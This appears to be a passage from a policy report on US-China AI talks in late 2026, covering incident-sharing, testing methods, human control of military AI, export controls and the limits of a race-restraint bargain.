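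Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to be narrow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which to share. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

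A warning channel does not solve the commitment problem. A trailing country that attacked because it expected the leader to dominate it would not be acting on a misunderstanding that better communication could correct.

#### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Comparing methods could help both countries make their models safer without either giving up its position in the race.

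Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That goes further than President Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

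The new understanding is hard to assess because it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz, points out that the ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and outsiders would have difficulty telling whether an officer had really made a decision or just approved what a computer suggested.

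While the two governments talked, the United States kept trying to hold China back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips and rented computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States withholds technology without offering to supply it in return for restraint, which is close to the opposite of a technology-sharing bargain.

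Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA, he believes the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the gap may be too small for China to trade away its place in the race. A wider gap might not produce a deal either, because the American government might then see less reason to offer one.

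China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. None of the agreements announced by then limited how fast either country could develop AI. Shared requirements for release could slow both countries down, but only if they also covered the models that companies use internally.
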